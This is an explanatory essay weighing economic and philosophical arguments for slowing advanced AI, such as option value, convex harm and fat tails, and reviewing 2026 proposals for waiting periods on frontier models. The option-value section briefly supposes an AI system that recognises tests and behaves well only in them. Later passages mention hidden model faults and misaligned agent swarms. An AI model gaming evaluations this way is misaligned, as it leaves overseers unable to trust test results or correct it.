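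Testing can show that a known kind of failure is rare. If a system passes n independent tests without a failure, people can be 95% confident that its failure rate is below about 3/n, as long as real use resembles the tests. After 3,000 clean tests, the rate is probably below 0.1%. That may be good enough for a system that a hospital uses ten times a day, but it would allow up to 1,000 failures a day in a system that people use a million times daily. Showing that the rate is below one in a million would take about three million clean tests. A computer can run that many for a routine task, but nobody can test how a system handles an emergency that no one has imagined.

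Tests can provide evidence that a model is too weak to do something dangerous, but the next model may be strong enough, as the AI Security Institute found with its Zero Energy network. The AES project showed that the result can also depend on how hard the tester tries, so a failed attempt is good evidence only about that model with the tools and effort used in the test.

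## Why unpredictability is itself treated as a risk

Economists and philosophers have offered several reasons why being unable to predict what advanced AI will do could justify holding back, but each depends on assumptions that hold for only some dangers. Unpredictability isn't obviously a reason for caution, because AI might also do far more good than people expect. Penicillin, for example, came from Alexander Fleming's chance discovery in 1928 that mould was killing the bacteria in one of his dishes.

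### Harm that grows faster than severity

Suppose disruptions range in severity from 0 to 10, and the harm they do is the square of their severity. A disruption that is certain to have a severity of 5 does 25 units of harm. One with an even chance of 0 or 10 has the same average severity but twice the expected harm:

(1/2 × 0²) + (1/2 × 10²) = 50

When harm is severity squared, expected harm equals the square of the average severity plus the variance, a standard measure of spread. Here the squared average and the variance are both 25.

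Harm is convex when each extra unit of severity does more damage than the last. A wider spread of possible outcomes then raises the expected harm, even if the average severity stays the same. Spread would make no difference if every unit did the same damage, and it would lower the expected harm if each extra unit did less. Many harms from AI are probably convex, at least up to a point. For example, ten neighbouring hospitals that fail together do more harm than ten that fail on different days. The curve flattens at the top of the scale, because little could be worse than extinction. MIRI already expects extinction by default, so on its view more uncertainty about the outcome would lower the expected harm.

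Each further benefit, by contrast, usually adds less than the last. A second £50,000 a year, for example, improves most people's lives less than the first. So if uncertainty widens the range of outcomes equally in both directions, the extra harm tends to outweigh the extra benefit.

People gain from unpredictability when they can discard the bad results. A drug company would rather test ten compounds with very different effects than ten mediocre ones, since it will sell only the best. Suppose a project is equally likely to be worth 20 or −10. It is worth 5 on average to someone who must live with the result, but 10 to someone who can abandon a failure at no cost. Whether unpredictability helps or harms people therefore depends largely on whether they can reverse what they have done.

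### Threats that are not on the list

Organisations usually prepare for trouble by listing threats and building a defence against each. Suppose a country's defences stop 90% of the serious events on its list and none that the list omits. If 80% of serious events are on the list, the country stops 72% of them. If only 40% are, it stops 36%, and improving the defences from 90% to 99% effective raises that only to about 40%.

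Suppose that defences designed for a list of predicted events would stop 90% of those events and no others. General protection, such as spare equipment and staff who can work without computers, might stop only half of all serious events, but it would work equally well against unlisted ones. It would be the better choice if fewer than about 56% of serious events were on the list. Unpredictability therefore affects which defences a society should buy as well as how much it should spend.

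General protection takes time to build, and Sam Altman has given this as a reason to slow down. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that he called the Hugging Face incident the first security breach he had felt "viscerally" and said it had forced OpenAI to pause its model training. He later said on a podcast that the pace of AI development might have to allow society time "to harden" around new capabilities.

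Unpredictability also makes early rules less accurate. The Collingridge dilemma is that people often can't anticipate a technology's effects until it is too late to manage them easily. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei recalls that in 2023 and 2024 nobody knew exactly what form AI's dangers would take, so detailed laws might have created pointless paperwork and missed the most serious risks. Anthropic therefore supported laws that required developers to disclose their safety procedures and report serious incidents. Amodei now thinks the risks are clear enough to justify compulsory testing like that for aircraft. His account is a reason to doubt rules aimed at a danger nobody can yet describe, but it doesn't weaken the case for general preparations such as spare hospital beds.

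### Waiting to learn

In 1974 the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, and separately Claude Henry, studied irreversible choices such as whether to develop a wild valley. Waiting leaves both options open, while development permanently destroys the wilderness. If people might learn more about what the wilderness is worth, waiting has a value that ordinary cost-benefit analysis leaves out. This is called quasi-option value, which the OECD defines as the value of the information gained by delaying an irreversible commitment.

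Suppose a government must decide whether to permit a powerful AI system that nobody could later withdraw. Permitting it now brings a gain of 10 in the first period. In the second period, the system has an 80% chance of proving good, which is worth 100, and a 20% chance of proving bad, which costs 300. The ordinary calculation favours going ahead:

Permit now: 10 + (0.8 × 100) − (0.2 × 300) = 30

Now suppose that a period of testing would reveal which kind of system it was. The government could give up the first gain, wait, and permit the system only if it was good:

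Wait and learn: 0.8 × 100 = 80

Traeger (2013), in *What's the Option?*, shows how to split the 80 into two parts. The first is the 20 that the government could expect from permitting the system in the second period even if it learned nothing. The other 60 is the quasi-option value, which here equals the expected loss that learning allows the government to avoid. Traeger proves that acting at once is best only when its ordinary value, here 30, exceeds the sum of the two parts.

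Small changes to the example can reverse the answer.

| Change to the example | Value of permitting now | Value of waiting |
|---|---|---|
| None | 30 | 80 |
| Waiting teaches nothing | 30 | 20 |
| The first-period gain is 70 | 90 | 80 |
| People can withdraw a bad system before it does harm | 90 | 80 |
| A rival releases a similar system anyway, with the same later effects | 30 | 20 |

Waiting can be the better choice even if the tests are not very good. If they caught only one bad system in five and never rejected a good one, waiting would be worth 32, slightly more than permitting the system at once. But a system that recognised the tests and behaved well in them could reduce the value of waiting further.

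People also learn by using a technology, which a complete stop would prevent. *Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) models a company that learns about a technology both as it scales up and as time passes. Scaling up is risky because the company can't reverse it, while waiting delays any benefits. The company may also want to scale up too fast, because it captures more of the gains than the rest of society or suffers less of the harm. Under an adaptive speed limit, regulators cap how far the company can go in each period and adjust the cap as evidence arrives. The paper proves that this policy gives the best guarantee against the worst case, and that it is the only policy with that guarantee that regulators would never have reason to abandon later. However, the model has one company and one regulator, so it doesn't cover a rival in another country who ignores the limit.

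When to slow down is a separate problem. Stronger models can make safety research more productive, and lessons from today's models may not apply to later ones. Suppose a three-month pause now would yield 10 units of safety knowledge, with 4 still useful when the most dangerous systems arrived. The same pause a year later might yield 15 units, with 12 still useful. The later pause would produce more useful knowledge, but people would be less protected during the intervening year, and researchers would be studying a more dangerous model. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) weighs these effects in a mathematical model. In the model, a later slowdown is better only if safety researchers can learn faster from stronger systems and today's lessons would have lost some of their value by then. Even if both conditions hold, the extra danger may be too great.

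Amodei gives a similar reason for changing his mind about pausing. He writes that it made little sense in 2023 because studying the models of the time to understand advanced AI was like experimenting on bacteria to understand human psychology. He thinks current models provide plenty of evidence about what can go wrong, and that an extra year or two of alignment work could greatly reduce the risk.

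### How far to trust a tiny estimate

In 2010 Toby Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg examined estimates of very unlikely disasters, such as the chance that a particle accelerator would destroy the Earth. When experts calculate that a disaster has a one-in-a-million chance, the figure assumes that their reasoning is sound. The full probability has two parts:

P(disaster) = P(disaster if sound) × P(sound) + P(disaster if flawed) × P(flawed)

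Suppose there is a one-in-a-thousand chance that the reasoning is flawed, and that in that case the disaster has a one-in-a-hundred chance. The second part is then:

1/1,000 × 1/100 = 1/100,000

This is ten times the experts' estimate, so nearly all the risk comes from the chance that they have made a mistake. Good physicists do make such mistakes. In 1954 American scientists expected a hydrogen bomb test, Castle Bravo, to release energy equal to about 6 million tonnes of TNT. It released 15 million. They had wrongly assumed that one form of lithium would contribute almost nothing.

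The calculation needs an estimate of how likely the disaster is if the reasoning is flawed. If that were also one in a million, the possibility of a mistake would not change the overall risk. A person therefore needs an independent reason to think the disaster is possible, because the fallibility of experts alone doesn't make an imaginary danger serious.

The same calculation lowers very high estimates. Suppose someone is 99% sure of catastrophe but accepts a 10% chance that their argument is flawed, and would put the risk at 5% if it were. Their overall estimate should be about 90%. Someone who puts the risk at one in a million, with the same 10% chance of a flaw and the same 5% fallback, should raise their estimate to about 0.5%, 5,000 times their original figure. Doubts about the reasoning therefore make it hard to defend either a probability near zero for an AI catastrophe or near-certainty.

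### Weitzman's fat tails

The economist Martin Weitzman argued in 2009 that sparse evidence can make extreme outcomes much more likely than they look. Suppose a quantity follows a normal distribution and people know its average and standard deviation. The chance that it exceeds the average by five standard deviations is about one in 3.5 million. If they know the average but must estimate the standard deviation from only four observations, a standard statistical method puts the chance at about one in 270. The chance is higher because the quantity may vary more than it did in those four observations, even if the quantity itself hasn't changed. Economists call a distribution fat-tailed when it gives extreme outcomes more probability than a normal distribution does.

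Fat tails matter most when damage grows at least as fast as its probability falls. In this illustration, each row has ten times the damage of the row before.

| Damage | Probability, falling 100-fold each time | Contribution to expected damage | Probability, falling 10-fold each time | Contribution to expected damage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 0.01 | 1% | 0.01 |
| 10 | 0.01% | 0.001 | 0.1% | 0.01 |
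| 100 | 0.0001% | 0.0001 | 0.01% | 0.01 |
| All rows, continued without end | | About 0.011 | | No limit |

In the model Weitzman applied to climate change, harm grows so steeply as people approach ruin that any fat tail makes the expected loss infinite. Taken literally, this would mean society should give up almost everything it has to reduce the danger slightly.

The economist William Nordhaus replied that the result depends on special assumptions, including a fat enough tail and a loss of welfare that grows without limit as consumption approaches zero. People don't behave as if the loss were unlimited, since they accept small risks of death every day for minor benefits. Nordhaus also pointed out that people may learn of a danger and respond in time. The economist Robert Pindyck showed that if the possible loss is capped, a fat tail need not justify more spending than a thin one. Weitzman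 himself took the theorem as a warning that cost-benefit results can depend heavily on assumptions about extremes that nobody has observed. He did not think society should spend without limit.

Weitzman's warning about fat tails is less useful for extinction and permanent disempowerment by AI than for smaller harms. Those two losses would be enormous but finite, so the expected loss is finite too. In surveys, researchers also put the probability of these outcomes at several per cent, which is too high to be a remote tail. With smaller harms, planners may be tempted to prepare for a typical AI accident and ignore one a hundred times worse.

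### Precaution on both sides

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein objects that a strict precautionary rule can forbid every option. If a government bans anything that might cause a catastrophe until somebody proves it safe, it can't permit advanced AI, because nobody can prove that AI is safe. But it can't ban AI either, because a ban might leave the country without a medicine it needs in a pandemic, and nobody can prove that this won't happen. People who think the rule gives a clear answer are usually considering the dangers of only one option.

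This objection defeats the strict rule, but Sunstein still supports special attention to catastrophes whose probabilities nobody can estimate, as long as governments also consider the downsides of the precautions. The option-value calculation already does this, since it subtracts the benefits lost by waiting and can favour going ahead.

Those gains could be large. Amodei, whose father died of a disease a few years before researchers found a cure, believes AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years. About 60 million people die each year. If advanced AI would prevent a tenth of those deaths, a year's delay would cost 6 million lives. With about 8.2 billion people alive, the delay would still save more lives than it cost if it reduced the chance of extinction by more than:

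6 million / 8.2 billion ≈ 0.07 percentage points

If AI would prevent every death, the threshold would be about 0.7 percentage points. Delay would also have an economic cost. World output is over $110 trillion a year, so if AI would raise it by 1%, a year's delay would mean losing more than $1.1 trillion, slightly above Carlsmith's damage threshold. On these figures, a fairly small reduction in risk would justify a year's delay, but if nobody learned anything or was protected during that year, the delay would only lead to more deaths.

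A short delay could also become a permanent one. *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump*, by the pseudonymous writer wolajacy (2026), argues that AI progress depends on investors' confidence, which would be hard to restore after a pause. On this view, never developing superintelligence would be worse than a moderate existential risk. The danger to investment is real, but it is a stronger argument against a long, open-ended pause than against a rule that adds a few months.

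### Unknown benefits and tiny probabilities

Even if a technology's unforeseen effects are as likely to be good as bad, waiting to learn more can be better than taking an irreversible step now. Suppose the unknown effects of such a step are equally likely to be worth 100 or −100. Taking it now is worth nothing on average. Someone who can first find out which it is will take the step only if the effects are good, so waiting is worth 50 on average. This argument applies only to benefits that will still be there later, such as those of a new material. If a cure is delayed by a year, it can't help the people who die during that year.

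A more awkward objection is that very small probabilities of vast harm could dominate every decision. Suppose a stranger says that if you give him £10, there is a one-in-a-trillion chance that he will save a thousand trillion lives. Multiplying these gives 1,000 expected lives, far more than almost any charity could save for £10. Philosophers call this Pascal's mugging. Anyone who decides by this calculation alone will hand over the money, and will do the same for the next stranger who promises a bigger number. Ord and colleagues' point makes the problem worse, since it gives people a reason not to dismiss tiny probabilities.

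No general solution to Pascal's mugging has won wide acceptance, but the case for caution about AI does not need one. A 5% risk is alarming without multiplying it by trillions of future lives. But someone who puts the risk at one in a billion, and relies on the size of the future to make it matter, is in much the same position as the victim in that thought experiment.

The argument from option value is the strongest of the arguments for caution because it includes the drawbacks of delay and states when waiting is a mistake. The argument from convex harm is sound for damage to connected systems, and the one from flawed reasoning is a good answer to people who put the risk near zero. These arguments support delay when a step is hard to reverse, people can use the time to learn or prepare, and rivals will also wait, but they don't show that every unpredictable technology should be delayed.

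### Proposals to pace development

On 28 July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies wrote in a statement called "Pacing the Frontier" that AI might speed up its own development beyond people's ability to understand or control it, and that society "may need the option to buy time" (Mowshowitz, *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*). *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the signatories included Dario Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for slowing down, but did not ask any company to slow down yet. OpenAI endorsed the aim, saying that AI development might one day speed up so much that the world would need to pace it.

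Preparing the option to slow AI down costs much less than using it. The world might fund verification methods it never needs, but if it waits until they are needed, it may be too late to invent them. The signatories also wanted outside help because a company that slows down alone may only lose its lead to a less careful rival, as in the last row of the option-value table. In a September letter on the New York State Assembly's website (2026), state legislators behind three AI safety laws called on the companies to coordinate. They thought joint efforts to pace development were probably the only way to prevent a catastrophe.

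Amodei proposed three steps that month, partly because he feared what a more capable swarm of misaligned agents could do. Each company would give outside evaluators roughly the access its own employees have, companies in democracies would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and democratic governments would seek agreements with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed to the first step. The White House was less enthusiastic. Saunders (2026) reports in *AIPolitics 29* that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, told the companies to slow down if they wanted to, without pretending that they needed permission. House Speaker Mike Johnson opposed a moratorium and warned about China. On 29 September the companies signed a voluntary accord at the White House.

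In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) called for legislation that would require risk assessments, outside testing and evaluators inside companies. The legislation would also set a speed limit on AI that improves AI and let the government block dangerous training or releases. Amodei still opposed a pause, calling it "both infeasible and undesirable", because the benefits of AI are great and authoritarian states might build advanced AI first.

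The speed limit would be a waiting period. For perhaps 60 to 90 days, a company could not use a much more capable new model to improve its successors' capabilities, and an agency could lengthen the wait substantially. This resembles Koh and Sanguanmoo's adaptive limit, since work would continue while regulators adjusted the pace. *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026) describes how such a rule might work. A developer would file a digital fingerprint of the model with an auditor, then use the model only for safety tests until the period ended. In an emergency, the auditor could release it early for one purpose. The wait might start at ten days and grow, because problems that involve groups of agents or very long tasks take longer to appear.

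### How much time a waiting period buys

*Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) estimates the effect of a waiting period using the AI Futures Project's model of AI progress. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) uses the same model, so the two sets of results are not independent.

| Measure | Milestone | Estimated delay |
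|---|---|---|
| 60 to 90 days | AI fully automates AI research | About 2 months |
| 60 to 90 days | AI can do nearly all white-collar work | 3.5 to 5 months |
| 60 days | Superintelligence | 126 days |
| 14 days | Superintelligence | 37 days |

The delays are short because researchers can carry on with the previous model, which is only slightly weaker. All are far shorter than the extra year or two that Amodei had said could greatly reduce the risk. Anthropic has promised to try waiting 14 days. It has also delayed the initial training of its next model by six weeks, which Lifland estimates will postpone dangerous capabilities by two or three days.

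The wait also allows 60 days of testing, which might find a hidden fault in a model before the model could pass it on to its successor. The rule could therefore be worthwhile even if it hardly delayed superintelligence, provided the tests were good enough.

Some critics want a complete stop. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares AI companies to someone driving at 90 km/h through thick fog near the edge of the Grand Canyon. Slowing to 50 km/h would not be enough, and Häggström thinks the 14-day wait is more like slowing to 85. The comparison suggests that a speed is safe only if the driver can stop within the distance they can see. A car at 50 km/h needs about 25 metres to stop, which is too far for a driver who can hardly see their own hand. Stopping is of limited use if the fog never lifts, so supporters of a pause need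 to explain what people would learn during it.

Lifland thinks researchers are more than a year or two from knowing how to align superintelligence with high confidence, and that the United States' lead over China is shorter than the time they need. He would pause AI research at once to gain time and show China that the United States is serious, then try to negotiate an international slowdown. If China seemed determined to race regardless, he would resume research as slowly as the United States could without losing. However, the pause might use up part of the lead that gives the United States its bargaining power.

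### The charge of regulatory capture

Sacks called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", meaning that large companies would use regulation to protect themselves from competitors. VandeHei and Allen (2026), in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*, quote Sacks's argument that the rules would impose fixed costs which big laboratories could absorb but makers of small custom models could not. A £5 million assessment, for example, would cost 0.05% of revenue for a company with revenue of £10 billion, and 25% for one with revenue of £20 million.

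Lawmakers could reduce this problem by exempting small models. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei proposed compulsory testing only for models trained with more than a set amount of computing power, and the waiting period would cover only models much more capable than existing ones. But VandeHei and Allen note that safety advocates also worry about smaller models, especially those that people can download and alter.

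The evidence about motives is mixed. Amodei wrote in September that coordinated pacing would let companies do safety work without giving up "commercial advantage", which is what a critic would expect the market leaders to want. But *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) also quotes Amodei arguing that states should mostly remain free to pass stricter laws, and that companies that obey the rules should still be liable for harm they carelessly cause. A company that wanted regulation only to shield itself would be unlikely to ask for either. A rule that suits Anthropic could still protect the public, so lawmakers need to judge the waiting period by what it would achieve and how much it would burden smaller companies.

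A waiting period has option value only if somebody will act on what the tests find. In the two-period example, a government that would permit the system whatever the tests found would expect 20 from waiting and 30 from going ahead at once. Under Amodei's plan, the government could overrule a company that carried on after an alarm, as OpenAI carried on before the Hugging Face attack. VandeHei and Allen found no new laws and no real enforcement by 2 December, so companies could still decide whether to heed a warning.
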